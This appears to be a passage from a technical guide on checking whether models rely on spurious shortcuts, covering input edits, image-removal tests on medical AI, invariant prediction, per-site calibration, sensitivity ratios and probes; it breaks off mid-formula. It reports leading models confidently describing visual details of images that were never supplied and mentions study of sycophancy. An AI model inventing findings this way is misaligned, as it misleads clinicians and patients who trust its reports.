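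The system also removes several patterns at once when they occur in the same text, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat each measured effect as an upper limit on that pattern's own contribution. On a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or harmless, both models appeared to use all ten patterns found. A stricter test, which removed one pattern and kept the others, confirmed only nine for BERT.

For film reviews labelled positive or negative, the method found no reliance on any of the 13 patterns it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words of praise and complaint are part of what the label measures. The classifier may still use those words, though. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so an editor who removed one word of praise presumably replaced it with another.

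The screen in step 4 needs cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The two-cue example has 10 cases in which S is "yes" and the outcome is "no". The S model answers "yes" in all 10. The C model answers "yes" in 1 of them, the same 10% rate as in the 90 cases where both S and the outcome are "no", so the screen flags only the S model. If S always agreed with the outcome, those 10 cases wouldn't exist and the screen couldn't run.

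In the wristband example, the screen makes a different error. It would flag a model for using the wristband even though the model reads only the symptom. The wristband always occurs with the symptom, and the model answers "yes" for every patient with the symptom, including some who don't have the outcome. Removing the wristband from the record wouldn't change the model's answers, which would show that the model doesn't use it. A checker who suspects that two cues always occur together should therefore skip the screen and edit the records instead.

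### Changing one feature of an image

Changing one feature of a photograph is harder than changing an entry in a table or a word in a sentence. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) uses an image generator trained on the same kind of pictures as the model under test. The generator builds each picture from thousands of numbers, many of which control a recognisable feature such as lighting, pose or eyebrow shape.

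Their tool, Detect, first generates a picture and estimates which of these numbers most affect the model's output. It changes those numbers one at a time by a fixed amount, generating a new picture and running the model on it after each change. If the output shifts by more than a set threshold, a second AI model that handles images and text compares the two pictures and classifies the changed feature as relevant or irrelevant to the task. Detect labels influential but irrelevant features as spurious and uses the relevant ones to look for errors near the point where the model's answer should change.

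Changing the eyebrows, facial expression or sunlight in an image lowered a glasses detector's confidence and sometimes made it miss glasses that were plainly visible. Across the experiments, convolutional networks fully retrained for the task tended to rely on local details that often accompany the target, while transformers with less task-specific training relied more on global features such as the surroundings. The tool found such shortcuts in highly accurate models.

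The generator doesn't separate features perfectly. The numbers that Detect changes score 0.75 on a published measure of feature separation, compared with 0.54 for another set inside the same generator. When an edit makes a clear relevant change and a small irrelevant one, Detect ignores the small one. For example, if adding glasses also slightly reshapes the eyebrows, Detect attributes the whole effect to the glasses, even if the model was responding to the eyebrows. A generator trained only on pictures in which two features always occur together may be unable to change one without the other.

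Detect's definition of a spurious feature is also loose. One pair of pictures with a large enough shift is enough, so a checker can't tell from the label how often the feature matters. An AI model also judges whether a feature is irrelevant. That may be adequate for eyebrows and glasses, but in a medical scan a faint texture that looks irrelevant could be an early sign of disease.

### When an edit misleads

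An edit can create an input that makes no sense. If a checker changes a patient's asthma entry to "no" but the notes still mention an inhaler, the model may respond to the contradiction. A useful neutral edit would then create an equally odd contradiction about something unimportant, such as an old fracture. Some strange inputs are unavoidable, because separating the wristband from the symptom means creating a kind of patient the hospital has never had. The result still matters, since another hospital may have many such patients.

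An edit can also change two cues at once. If edits meant to flip S also flipped C in 6% of cases, the C model would change its answer in about 18 of 300 tests, and the checker would report that it relies on S, which it doesn't use. Where possible, the checker should edit each cue separately and then both together.

Testing the combination also catches the opposite mistake. Suppose the model can identify the hospital from either a code in the record or the style of the notes. Changing either one alone has no effect, so two separate tests would miss the model's heavy reliance on the hospital, but changing both together would reveal it.

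Flipping a cue tests reliance on that cue only, so a cue that nobody has named goes untested. UNMASK and Detect widen the search, but UNMASK can find only patterns that fit in a short program, and Detect can find only features that its generator can vary. Checkers can partly address this by changing the causal cue, C, and seeing whether the output follows. Flipping C changes none of the S model's answers, so even a checker who has never heard of S can tell that the model is using something else. The model that uses both cues moves by only 0.49 when C flips, compared with 0.80 for the C model. That shortfall is harder to interpret, because the model might be weighing C against another legitimate sign.

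### Removing the image from medical questions

A checker can also delete a whole part of the input. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks that pair images with written questions, three of them medical. They asked each question with the image and again without it, and didn't mention that it was missing. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99% and was highest for the medical ones.

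In a separate set of questions from 20 fields, all with the images removed, the models also confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi told Live Science (*AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, 2026) that a model may therefore give no warning when some images in an upload are corrupt or missing. Asadi and colleagues posted the work in March 2026, before peer review.

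They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading image model and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It can't have learned to read X-rays, so the questions must contain clues to the answers.

Part of the 70–80% figure comes from guessing, so it doesn't show what share of their answers the leading models get from the text. A model that is right 60% of the time with the image and 45% without it keeps 75% of its accuracy. But on questions with five options, it could score 20% by chance. Its accuracy above that level falls from 40 points to 25, so it keeps about 63%.

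A model can also use a cue heavily and lose no accuracy when the cue is removed. The model that reads both C and S is right in 90% of cases, and it remains so if S is missing and it falls back on C, although flipping S would have moved its output by 0.49. Removal tests measure how well a model can perform with the rest of the input, so they are better at exposing weak benchmarks than at measuring reliance.

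Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, combined image removal with several other changes to the inputs. They tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on picture questions from two medical journals. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. They then picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%.

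| Change to the 175 questions | GPT-5 without the image | GPT-5 with the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Options in a new order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 20.0% | 90.9% |

The last row is the most informative. Without the picture, GPT-5 did no better than chance once irrelevant options replaced the usual wrong ones, so the usual ones had probably helped it guess. It may have seen the questions in training, or learned which diagnoses tend to appear together and which of them is usually right. With the picture, the irrelevant options made the questions easier, as they would for a doctor.

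The evidence on the order of the options is weaker. Gu and colleagues take the drop from 37.7% to 32.0%, a net loss of 10 questions, as a sign that the model relies on position. They attribute the rise from 66.3% to 70.9%, a net gain of 8, to chance or to the image reducing the distraction from wrong options. Without images, scores fell for every model tested, which supports their view somewhat, but all the models answered the same questions with the options in the same new order. Counts of answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right would be more useful than the totals.

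GPT-4o usually refused to answer without images, which was the appropriate response. It therefore scored only 3.4%, which looks like the worst result in an accuracy table.

In their most direct test, Gu and colleagues replaced the pictures in 40 questions with ones that fitted a different option, so that a previously wrong answer became right. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they describe as brittle reliance on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the pictures would have kept its old answers and scored at most 16.7%, because the 83.3% that had been right were now wrong. GPT-5 must have changed its answer to match the new picture in at least a third of the questions, so the test is also good evidence that it was using the images. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder to read.

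In June 2026, the cardiologist Eric Topol (2026) announced that *Nature Medicine* had published stress tests of this kind on models including GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *The Illusion of Readiness* appears to be an earlier version of that paper, though it doesn't include Claude 3.5. One objection is that the models were already old. *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT* (2026), a post on Vinay Prasad's website, raises it against another *Nature Medicine* paper from that month, calling that paper obsolete because at least four months had passed since its last tests.

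The objection is fair about the scores of particular models. Asadi and colleagues partly answer it, since they still found high accuracy without images in newer models, but their results will go out of date too. The findings about the benchmarks should last longer, because if the text of a question gives away the answer, a better model can exploit it at least as well as an older one. A hospital choosing a system should therefore run these tests itself on the version it plans to use.

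### Testing in the deployed context

The result of an input test can depend on what else the model receives. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) studied this with small language models trained from scratch on artificial data. Each of 50 test worlds contained a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the records is the opposite of the true effect. Raising a variable X raised Y, but a hidden common cause made Y lower in the records where X was higher.

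Before each question, the model received a few records from the world. Some were observational (nobody had interfered with X), and others were interventional (someone had set X to a chosen value and recorded the result). Xun then asked what Y would be if someone set X to each of five values, and checked whether the answers rose or fell.

| Records supplied | Right direction | Nearly flat | Reversed |
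|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 of 50 | 14 | 29 |
| Both kinds | 18 of 50 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 of 50 | 5 | 4 |

Each row comes from a different model, trained on the same kind of records it received in the test, so the table can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training. To separate them, Xun took the model trained on both kinds of records and changed only its prompt, which always included interventional records. Of the 37 worlds that allowed a comparison, the model was right in 31 when the prompt also included one observational record, in 22 with two, and in 17 with four. The number of reversed answers rose from 1 to 11.

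Xun included a control, similar to a neutral edit, that replaced the contents of the four observational records with zeros but kept their format. In the 33 worlds that allowed this comparison, the model was right in 25 with the zeros and in 16 with the real records. Longer prompts alone therefore don't explain the errors.

The experiment also shows why a checker should repeat each measurement. Interventional records are random samples, so even a perfect reader of a single set would get the direction wrong in 26% of worlds. Averaging over eight sets reduced the error rate to 9%, about the rate of reversals in the last row of the table.

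The 41 correct answers are less impressive than they look, because the true effect was positive in all 50 worlds and a model that always predicted a rise would have been right every time. On a separate set of problems with effects in both directions, the model trained only on interventional records predicted a rise almost regardless of the evidence. After Xun retrained it on effects of both signs, it learned to read the direction from interventional records of the kind it had trained on, but it kept much of its bias toward predicting a rise on the separate problems. These are small models and artificial worlds, so the rates may not hold for a commercial system. For a checker, the important result is that one trained model gave opposite answers to the same causal question depending on the records supplied with it.

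The wording of a test can have a similar effect. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse than when they left the image out without saying so. A checker who announced the missing image would therefore underestimate how well the model can answer without it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that choices such as question format, the limit on answer length and whether to ask for step-by-step reasoning can change a model's accuracy by up to 70%. In an audit of medical language models by Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), prompts that introduced a cognitive bias changed the recommendations in 81% of fairness tests. The audit was adversarial, so this figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary prompts would change them.

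Testing a system on a bare question, without the deployed context, can miss reliance that appears in use or find reliance that doesn't. The checker needs to reproduce that context, including the standing instructions, retrieved documents, image compression and the settings that control the system's answers. A simple way to check the test setup is to replay a few hundred logged cases through it, unedited. If the outputs differ from the logged ones by more than they differ between repeated runs, the setup doesn't match the deployed system.

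Even when outputs match on unedited cases, the model might respond to traces of the editing itself, such as a smudge where someone has painted out a label. The neutral edit should therefore use the same tool and leave the same kind of trace.

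## Comparing behaviour across sites and periods

Unlike input tests, comparisons across sites and periods provide evidence on whether a cue's link to the outcome can break. If the cue affects the outcome through a fixed mechanism, the link should be the same at every site and in every period, but if the link depends on local practice, it should vary.

In the two-cue example, suppose the checker has records from the original hospital and from a second hospital where S agrees with the outcome only half the time.

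| Patients with | Share with the outcome, original hospital | Share with the outcome, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| C "yes" | 90% | 90% |
| S "yes" | 90% | 50% |
| C "yes" and S "yes" | 98.8% | 90% |
| C "yes" and S "no" | 50% | 90% |

Only the relation between C alone and the outcome is the same at both hospitals. Any prediction that uses S, even alongside C, means something different at the second hospital.

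This reasoning requires three assumptions. The environments must differ in the links the checker suspects. The way the outcome arises from its causes must be the same in every environment, which would not hold if one hospital faced a new variant of a disease. Finally, no unrecorded factor can influence both the outcome and the causal cue.

When C is a symptom, the share of patients with C who are sick depends on how common the disease is. If 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones have C, that share is 90% when half of the patients are sick, but only 50% when a tenth are. The checker should instead compare how often C occurs among the sick and among the healthy at each site and in each period, because these rates stay the same when the disease becomes more or less common.

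### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the principle into a statistical procedure:

1. Take every possible set of input features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the relation between those features and the outcome is the same in all environments. In a linear model, this means the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
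3. Discard the sets that fail.
4. Report only the features that belong to every remaining set.

If the assumptions hold and the tests use a 5% significance level, there is at least a 95% chance that every feature the procedure reports is a cause. It achieves this by often reporting nothing. With the two hospitals above, the set containing only C passes, but so does the empty set, because half of the patients at each hospital have the outcome. The two sets have no feature in common, so the procedure doesn't report C.

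Data from a third hospital could settle the question. Suppose C is an exposure that leads to the outcome, and 80% of the patients there have it. The outcome rate there is then 74%, so the empty set fails and the procedure reports C.

Testing every set is slow, since 20 features have over a million subsets. The results are also hard to check. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) notes that analysts can rarely tell from the data at hand whether a causal discovery method got the answer right. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) applies the same principle to a method that learns simple rules, and compares its choices with features already labelled causal. The method picked more causal features than random selection would have on four of six real datasets, while the ordinary version did so on two.

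The procedure analyses the data without running the deployed model, so even after learning that C is stable and S is not, a checker still has to find out which of them the model uses.

### Invariant risk minimisation

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) wanted to apply the principle to images, where the inputs are pixels and nobody can list the possible causes. Their example is a network that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures and 90% in another's stand on grass, the difference is a sign that grass is an unreliable cue.

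Their method, IRM, trains a network to convert each input into a representation for which the same final classifier is the best possible one in every environment. That is hard to compute, so the practical version adds a penalty to the usual training error:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w·f) at w = 1)² ].

Here Rₑ(f) is the error of model f in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies the model's output. If changing w from 1 would reduce the error in some environment, the slope of that error at w = 1 isn't zero, which adds a penalty. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight.

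A serious shortcut may produce only small differences between environments. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, and the random variation in X₁ and Y is twice as large in one environment as in the other. A model that predicts Y from X₂ alone has a best-fit coefficient of 0.95 in the first environment and 0.98 in the second. If someone set X₂ to an arbitrary value, that model's error could grow without limit.

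Later work found invariant risk minimization (IRM) unreliable. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a model that nearly satisfies the penalty and matches the correct model on almost all the training data. On other inputs, the constructed model behaves like an ordinarily trained one, so it fails in environments far from the training ones. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that most methods of this type, including IRM, do about as well as ordinary training on WILDS, a collection of benchmarks with real differences between hospitals, countries and other sources.

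*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that IRM did worse than ordinary training on an international registry of heart patients. Its accuracy in the worst-served subgroup was 89.9%, compared with 93.3% for ordinary training. However, the methods had no subgroup labels in this comparison, and IRM normally needs labels to define its environments, so the result is weak evidence of how IRM would do with well-chosen sites.

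### Calibration in every environment

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking a model's calibration separately at each site, which requires only logs. Suppose a model gives some patients a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85% of them are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the features behind that 0.9 relate differently to illness at the two hospitals, and the model may be using a shortcut. Pooling the hospitals could hide this difference, because the combined rate could be exactly 90%.

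The same thing happens to the model described earlier that trained on pooled cases from both hospitals.

| Model and input | Output | Original hospital | Second hospital | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C only, C "yes" | 0.90 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| S only, S "yes" | 0.90 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Trained on both hospitals, both cues "yes" | 0.95 | 98.8% | 90% | 95% |
| Trained on both hospitals, only C "yes" | 0.79 | 50% | 90% | 79% |

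The third model is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data and wrong at each hospital. Only the C model passes the check at both.

Wald and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated in every environment, its outputs relate to the outcome in the same way in all of them. For linear models with normally distributed features, they also prove that such a model gives no weight to spurious features, provided there are enough environments and they differ enough from one another. One version of the theorem requires more than twice as many environments as spurious features, so if each environment is a hospital, ten spurious features would require at least 21 hospitals.

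The idea has been tested on an artificial problem from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that closely resembles the two-cue example. On this problem, the practical version of IRM selects a model that still uses the unstable cue. Requiring calibration at both training sites leaves only the correct model and one that predicts the average risk for every case. Calibration is therefore a useful check only alongside a measure of accuracy.

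On real data, Wald and colleagues fine-tuned networks with a penalty for miscalibration at each training site. This raised an ordinarily trained network's accuracy in detecting tumours at a new hospital from 66.7% to 75.8%. That gain is uncertain because the original network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points over four training runs. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%, a large gain compared with the variation between runs. Wald and colleagues describe their theory as a motivation for the method rather than a full justification, since it covers only linear models and unlimited data.

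A model can pass this check while using a shortcut if it can recognise the hospital, as the larger network described earlier could.

Small differences also take many cases to detect. Distinguishing an outcome rate of 85% at one hospital from 95% at another with 80% power requires about 140 patients with predictions near 0.9 at each hospital.

### The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio

Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, propose a test for models that have already been trained, called the Normalised Sensitivity Ratio (NSR). It requires at least three environments and the ability to run the model:

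1. Choose one site as the reference, normally the one with the most cases.
2. Take a case from another site. Replace the value of feature j with a value drawn at random from the reference site, and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Run the model on both versions and record the size of the change in its output, ignoring direction.
4. Average these changes over the site's cases and over repeated draws (Vlontzos and colleagues use 50 per case). The result is the model's sensitivity to feature j at that site.
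5. Repeat for every site except the reference, and divide the variance of the sensitivities by the square of their mean.

In symbols, with x′ⱼ for the replacement value and r for the reference site:

Dⱼ(e) = average of |f(x with x′ⱼ) − f(x)| over cases from site e,

NSRⱼ = variance of Dⱼ(e) over sites e ≠ r, divided by (mean of Dⱼ(e) over sites e ≠ r)².

The theorem behind the test covers linear models. It assumes that causal features have the same distribution at every site and that each site shifts all the spurious features by the same amount. The other sites must not all be the same distance from the reference site. Under these conditions, the ratio is zero for every causal feature the model uses and positive for every spurious one.

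The sensitivities are easy to calculate for a feature with a normal distribution, a variance of 1 and a weight of 1 in the model. If a site's average differs from the reference by a, the sensitivity is

D = 1.13 e^(−a²/4) + a × erf(a/2),

where erf is the error function from statistics and a is the size of the difference, without its sign. With a reference and two other sites, four cases show what the ratio responds to.

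| Feature | Shifts at the two sites | Sensitivities | NSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, same distribution everywhere | 0 and 0 | 1.13 and 1.13 | 0 |
| Spurious | 1 and 3 | 1.40 and 3.02 | 0.13 |
| Spurious | +1 and −1 | 1.40 and 1.40 | 0 |
| Causal, distribution differs between sites | 1 and 3 | 1.40 and 3.02 | 0.13 |

In the second row, the mean is 2.21 and each sensitivity is 0.81 away from it, so the ratio is 0.81²/2.21², or about 0.13. This uses the population variance. The sample variance, which divides by one less than the number of values, would double the ratio to 0.27. With only two sites in total, there is a single sensitivity, so there is no variation to measure.

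The test misses the shortcut in the third row because the other two sites are equally far from the reference. Vlontzos and colleagues suggest trying each site as the reference and keeping the largest ratio. With the +1 site as the reference, the others are at distances 1 and 2, and the ratio is 0.04.

The last row shows a more serious problem. Age may be a genuine cause of an illness, but if one hospital has older patients than another, the test gives age the same score as a shortcut. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend first checking that the averages of the supposedly causal features are stable. To do that, the checker must already have a good idea of which features are causal.

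### What the ratio measures

Vlontzos and colleagues present the test as a way to tell which features a model relies on causally and which spuriously. It can't do this in the linear case, because the model's weight cancels out of the ratio. In the second row, a weight of 2 on the spurious feature gives sensitivities of 2.80 and 6.03, and a weight of 0.02 gives 0.028 and 0.060. The ratio is 0.13 for both models, although the first depends on the feature a hundred times as much as the second.

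Vlontzos and colleagues regard the cancellation as an advantage because the test can detect a spurious feature even when its weight is small. But it also means that the ratio for a linear model can be computed from the feature values at each site, without the model. The ratio therefore describes how a feature's distribution shifts, not how much the model relies on it. A checker needs to pair it with a measure of reliance, such as the paired-input test, and look first at features that score high on both.

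The formula also never uses the outcome, so it can't detect a change in a cue's link to the outcome unless the cue's distribution changes too. In the two-cue example, S is "yes" for half the patients at both hospitals, even though its link to the outcome differs. Adding a third hospital where S is also "yes" half the time would give the S model a sensitivity of 0.40 at every site and a ratio of zero. The test would then classify S as causal, while comparing calibration at each hospital would show that its link to the outcome varies.

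The paper's opening example has the same difficulty. A hospital's readmission model relies on the day of the week because the hospital's weekend triage concentrated severe cases on those days, and the model fails at a partner hospital with a different policy. If both hospitals spread their admissions over the week in similar proportions, the ratio for day of the week would still be close to zero.

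The test separated causal from spurious features perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 in all 30 repetitions, on synthetic data that met the assumptions and had at least five sites and shifts at least as large as the variation within a site. With two sites, performance fell to chance, as the theory predicts. When shifts are small, halving them cuts the ratio to about a sixteenth of its previous value, so weak shortcuts soon become hard to distinguish from noise.

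The evidence from real data is much weaker. Vlontzos and colleagues used bike-sharing records, divided into five groups by month, with 12 features for predicting demand. Eight features, including temperature and hour of the day, were classified as causal from domain knowledge, and four, including month and season, as proxies. They report that the test recovered six of the eight causal features, with a precision of 0.75 among the seven it ranked as most likely to be causal.

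Choosing seven features at random would give a precision of 0.67, because two thirds of the features are causal. The test improves on this by about half a feature. Its best version had an AUROC of 0.69, and the linear version had 0.48. The reported numbers are not quite consistent. Six causal features among the top seven would give a precision of 0.86, and a separate result has 10 of 12 features classified correctly but also four errors.

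The data don't meet the test's assumptions either, because average temperature, one of the causal features, differs by 6.2–9.4 °C between the groups. Dividing the records by month also guarantees that month and season will shift, so a high ratio for them partly reflects the grouping. On a second dataset, about wine quality, precision was at most 0.57, compared with 0.55 for random choice.

### Choosing environments

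The checker should choose environments where the suspected link is likely to differ. If that link involves a scanner, the checker can compare hospitals with different scanners, or the months before and after one hospital replaced its scanner. Other things may have changed over those months, so a hospital that kept its old scanner is a useful comparison.

Splitting one dataset at random won't reveal whether a model relies on shortcuts, because every part contains the same ones. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the creators of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be alike. This removed information about which features were stable from one writer to another.

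Dividing the data by something the outcome affects can be worse. Suppose S is a stamp that clerks put on a file after the outcome. If a checker treats stamped and unstamped files as two environments, the outcome occurs in 98.8% of patients with C in one environment and 50% in the other, so the causal cue looks unstable. Peters and colleagues allow the data to be divided only by variables that the outcome doesn't influence, such as those recorded before it. Admission date would normally qualify, but length of stay might not.

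Merging similar sites gives more cases per environment and more precise estimates, but it removes comparisons that could reveal a shortcut. The checker should decide on the grouping before looking at the results, or correct for having tried several groupings.

Agreement between many sites is weak evidence that a model is right if the sites share the practice that creates a misleading link. A hundred clinics that follow the same prescribing guideline would all show the PREDICT example's link between blood pressure drugs and higher risk. The pneumonia records came from 78 hospitals, but if all of them gave asthmatics intensive care, comparing the hospitals would not have revealed the problem.

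A feature's relation to the outcome may be stable only because nobody has changed the practice behind it. Fokoué overlooks this possibility in the proof of his main theorem, where he assumes that a feature whose relation to the outcome never changes must be causal.

A checker should count environments separately for each suspected shortcut. If ten hospitals share the same triage rules but use three makes of scanner between them, they provide three environments for testing scanner-based shortcuts but only one for testing triage-based ones.

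### Other reasons for a drop at a new site

A model that uses only causal cues can still do worse at a new site. The C model, which was 90% accurate at the original hospital, could lose accuracy at another for several reasons unrelated to S.

| Change at the new hospital | Effect on the C model | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| C is a symptom, and a tenth of the patients are sick instead of half | Accuracy stays at 90%, but only 50% of patients given 0.9 are sick | Weight the cases to match the original share of sick patients |
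| Staff record the wrong outcome for 20% of patients | Accuracy falls to 74% | Have experts review a sample of the recorded outcomes |
| A different device misreads C for 20% of patients | Accuracy falls to 74% | Measure the same patients with both devices |
| A new treatment weakens the link, so C agrees with the outcome in 70% of cases | Accuracy falls to 70% | Ask what changed in care, and compare the periods before and after |

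The first row produces the same calibration failure as the S model where S is random, with a prediction of 0.9 and a rate of 50%. Only the S model's accuracy also falls to 50%.

Outcomes may also just be harder to predict at some sites. In the numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the best rule that holds everywhere uses only the cause, but its average squared error is 10 at one site and 20 at the other. Invariant causal prediction would wrongly reject the true cause here, because it requires errors to have the same distribution at every site.

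Gourabathina and colleagues list further reasons a model might fail for particular groups, including too few training examples of a group or an outcome, and characteristics that never appeared in training. Clinicians at the new site may also act on the predictions more often, which changes the outcomes.

Running the paired-input test on patients from the new hospital helps to distinguish a shortcut from these other explanations. Flipping S does not change the C model's output in any row of the table. If flipping S substantially changes a model's output, and the records show that S agrees with the outcome less often than before, the checker can estimate how much of the drop in accuracy the shortcut explains. One way is to reweight the new cases so that S agrees with the outcome as often as it did at the original hospital, then score the model again. For the S model, this would restore accuracy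 to 90%.

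## Reading the model's internal states with probes

A checker who can read a network's activations can train a probe to predict a chosen property from them. Unlike an input test, a probe can show whether the network contains information about a cue even when the output doesn't reveal it.

### Building a linear probe

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's activations into new ones. A language model also splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of activations for each. A linear probe gives every activation a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

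P(property is "yes") = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of the probe's weights, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe changes only w and b, not the network.

1. Choose a property with a known value for every case, such as whether the patient has a wristband.
2. Choose a layer and a token position. The last token is a common choice because the network has processed the whole text by then.
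3. Run the network on the cases and store the activations.
4. Fit the probe on some of the cases, and use others to choose its settings.
5. Test it on cases that played no part in steps 2 to 4.
6. Score it separately on cases where the property disagrees with the cues that usually accompany it.
7. Fit the same kind of probe to a control task, which has random labels.
8. Test the original probe, without refitting it, on cases from a new environment.

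Testing a probe on held-out cases is essential because a network may compute thousands of activations per token. When activations outnumber training cases, a linear probe can usually fit even random labels perfectly.

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) notes that probing a middle layer can work better than probing the last one, particularly when the test data differ from the training data. A checker can try several layers, but picking the one with the highest test score makes the result look better than it is.

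### What a high score shows

A probe's high score on new cases shows that a simple formula can recover the property from the activations, but the network may encode only something correlated with the property.

Suppose a network encodes C and nothing about S. A probe trained to predict S can do no better than output the value of C. The cues agree in 164 of the 200 cases, so the probe predicts S with 82% accuracy even though the network doesn't encode S. The probe is wrong in all 36 cases where the cues disagree.

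| What the activations contain | Probe for S, all cases | Cases where the cues disagree | Second hospital, where S is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| C only | 82% | 0% | 50% |
| Only the number of cues that are "yes" | 91% | 50% | 75% |
| S, with or without C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The disagreement test works only if the checker fits the probe on ordinary cases. In the disagreement cases, S is always the opposite of C, so a probe fitted to those cases alone could score 100% by reversing C. The checker can instead fit and test the probe on equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing cases. C then contains no information about S, so the probe scores 50% on the network that encodes only C.

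In the wristband example there are no disagreements, so the checker has to create some by editing records.

Even a score of 100% in every column doesn't show that the network uses S. The network receives S as part of its input, so its early layers may contain S even if the later ones don't use it. To find out whether S affects the output, the checker has to change the activations as well as read them. A low score is also inconclusive, because the network may store the property in another layer or in a form that a linear formula can't extract.

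### Control tasks and other baselines

A probe can also learn the task itself instead of reading an answer the network has already worked out. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to measure this. They assigned each word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which label goes with which word.

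Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In their experiments, a nonlinear probe that identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model, scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer researchers choose to probe. They found that probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second, but much less selective.

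A hospital could set a similar control task by giving each drug name a random "yes" or "no" and training the probe to predict these labels. This would detect memorisation but not the 82% problem. A simple probe could fail the control task and still predict S from C, so the checker needs both tests.

Another useful baseline predicts correctness from the text of the answer alone. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had language models write conclusions to logical arguments, then trained probes on the models' activations to predict which conclusions were correct. Ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than the probes did. For one model, the AUROC was 0.95 for the visible features and 0.82 for the probe under strict marking. The errors were easy to detect from the text because the models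 often failed by writing fragments.

To test whether a probe detects a model's response to a cue in the prompt, the checker can run the same probe with the cue removed. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines prompts that push a model toward a particular answer. The researchers trained a probe to separate the questions on which the model gave in from those on which it resisted. The model might be easier to influence on harder questions, so the probe could have been detecting difficulty. The researchers therefore repeated the test without the cue and counted only the difference in AUROC as evidence of a response to the cue.

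### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out that several descriptions of the world may be readable from the same activations, and that an ordinary probe can't show which one the model uses. They propose an inductive bias probe, which instead tests how a model generalises when it learns something new from a small amount of data.

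The tester first postulates a world model, which assigns a state to every input. In a board game, the state is the position of the pieces, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same state. The procedure for yes/no outputs is:

1. Give each state a random "yes" or "no" label, and draw 100 labelled examples.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on them, meaning continue its training on the new task.
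3. Run the copy on inputs it wasn't trained on.
4. Repeat this with new random labels until there are 100 copies.
5. Measure how often the copies give the same answer to inputs in the same state, and different answers to inputs in different states.

Vafa and colleagues call the two results R-IB and D-IB, and scale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary because a model that gave every input the same answer would score perfectly on R-IB.

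To use this on the two-cue example, a checker could assume that C alone is the state and label only records where C and S agree, so that both cues fit the labels equally well. The copies' answers on the records where C and S disagree would then show which cue the network tends to learn.

#### Planetary orbits

The main experiment uses orbits, where the correct world model is Newton's. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and turned the positions of the sun and planets into sequences totalling 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million parameters, and its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains.)

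They then created 100 small datasets in which the output was a simple function of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). Copies of the model fine-tuned on these datasets often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state.

Another test used gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

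F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

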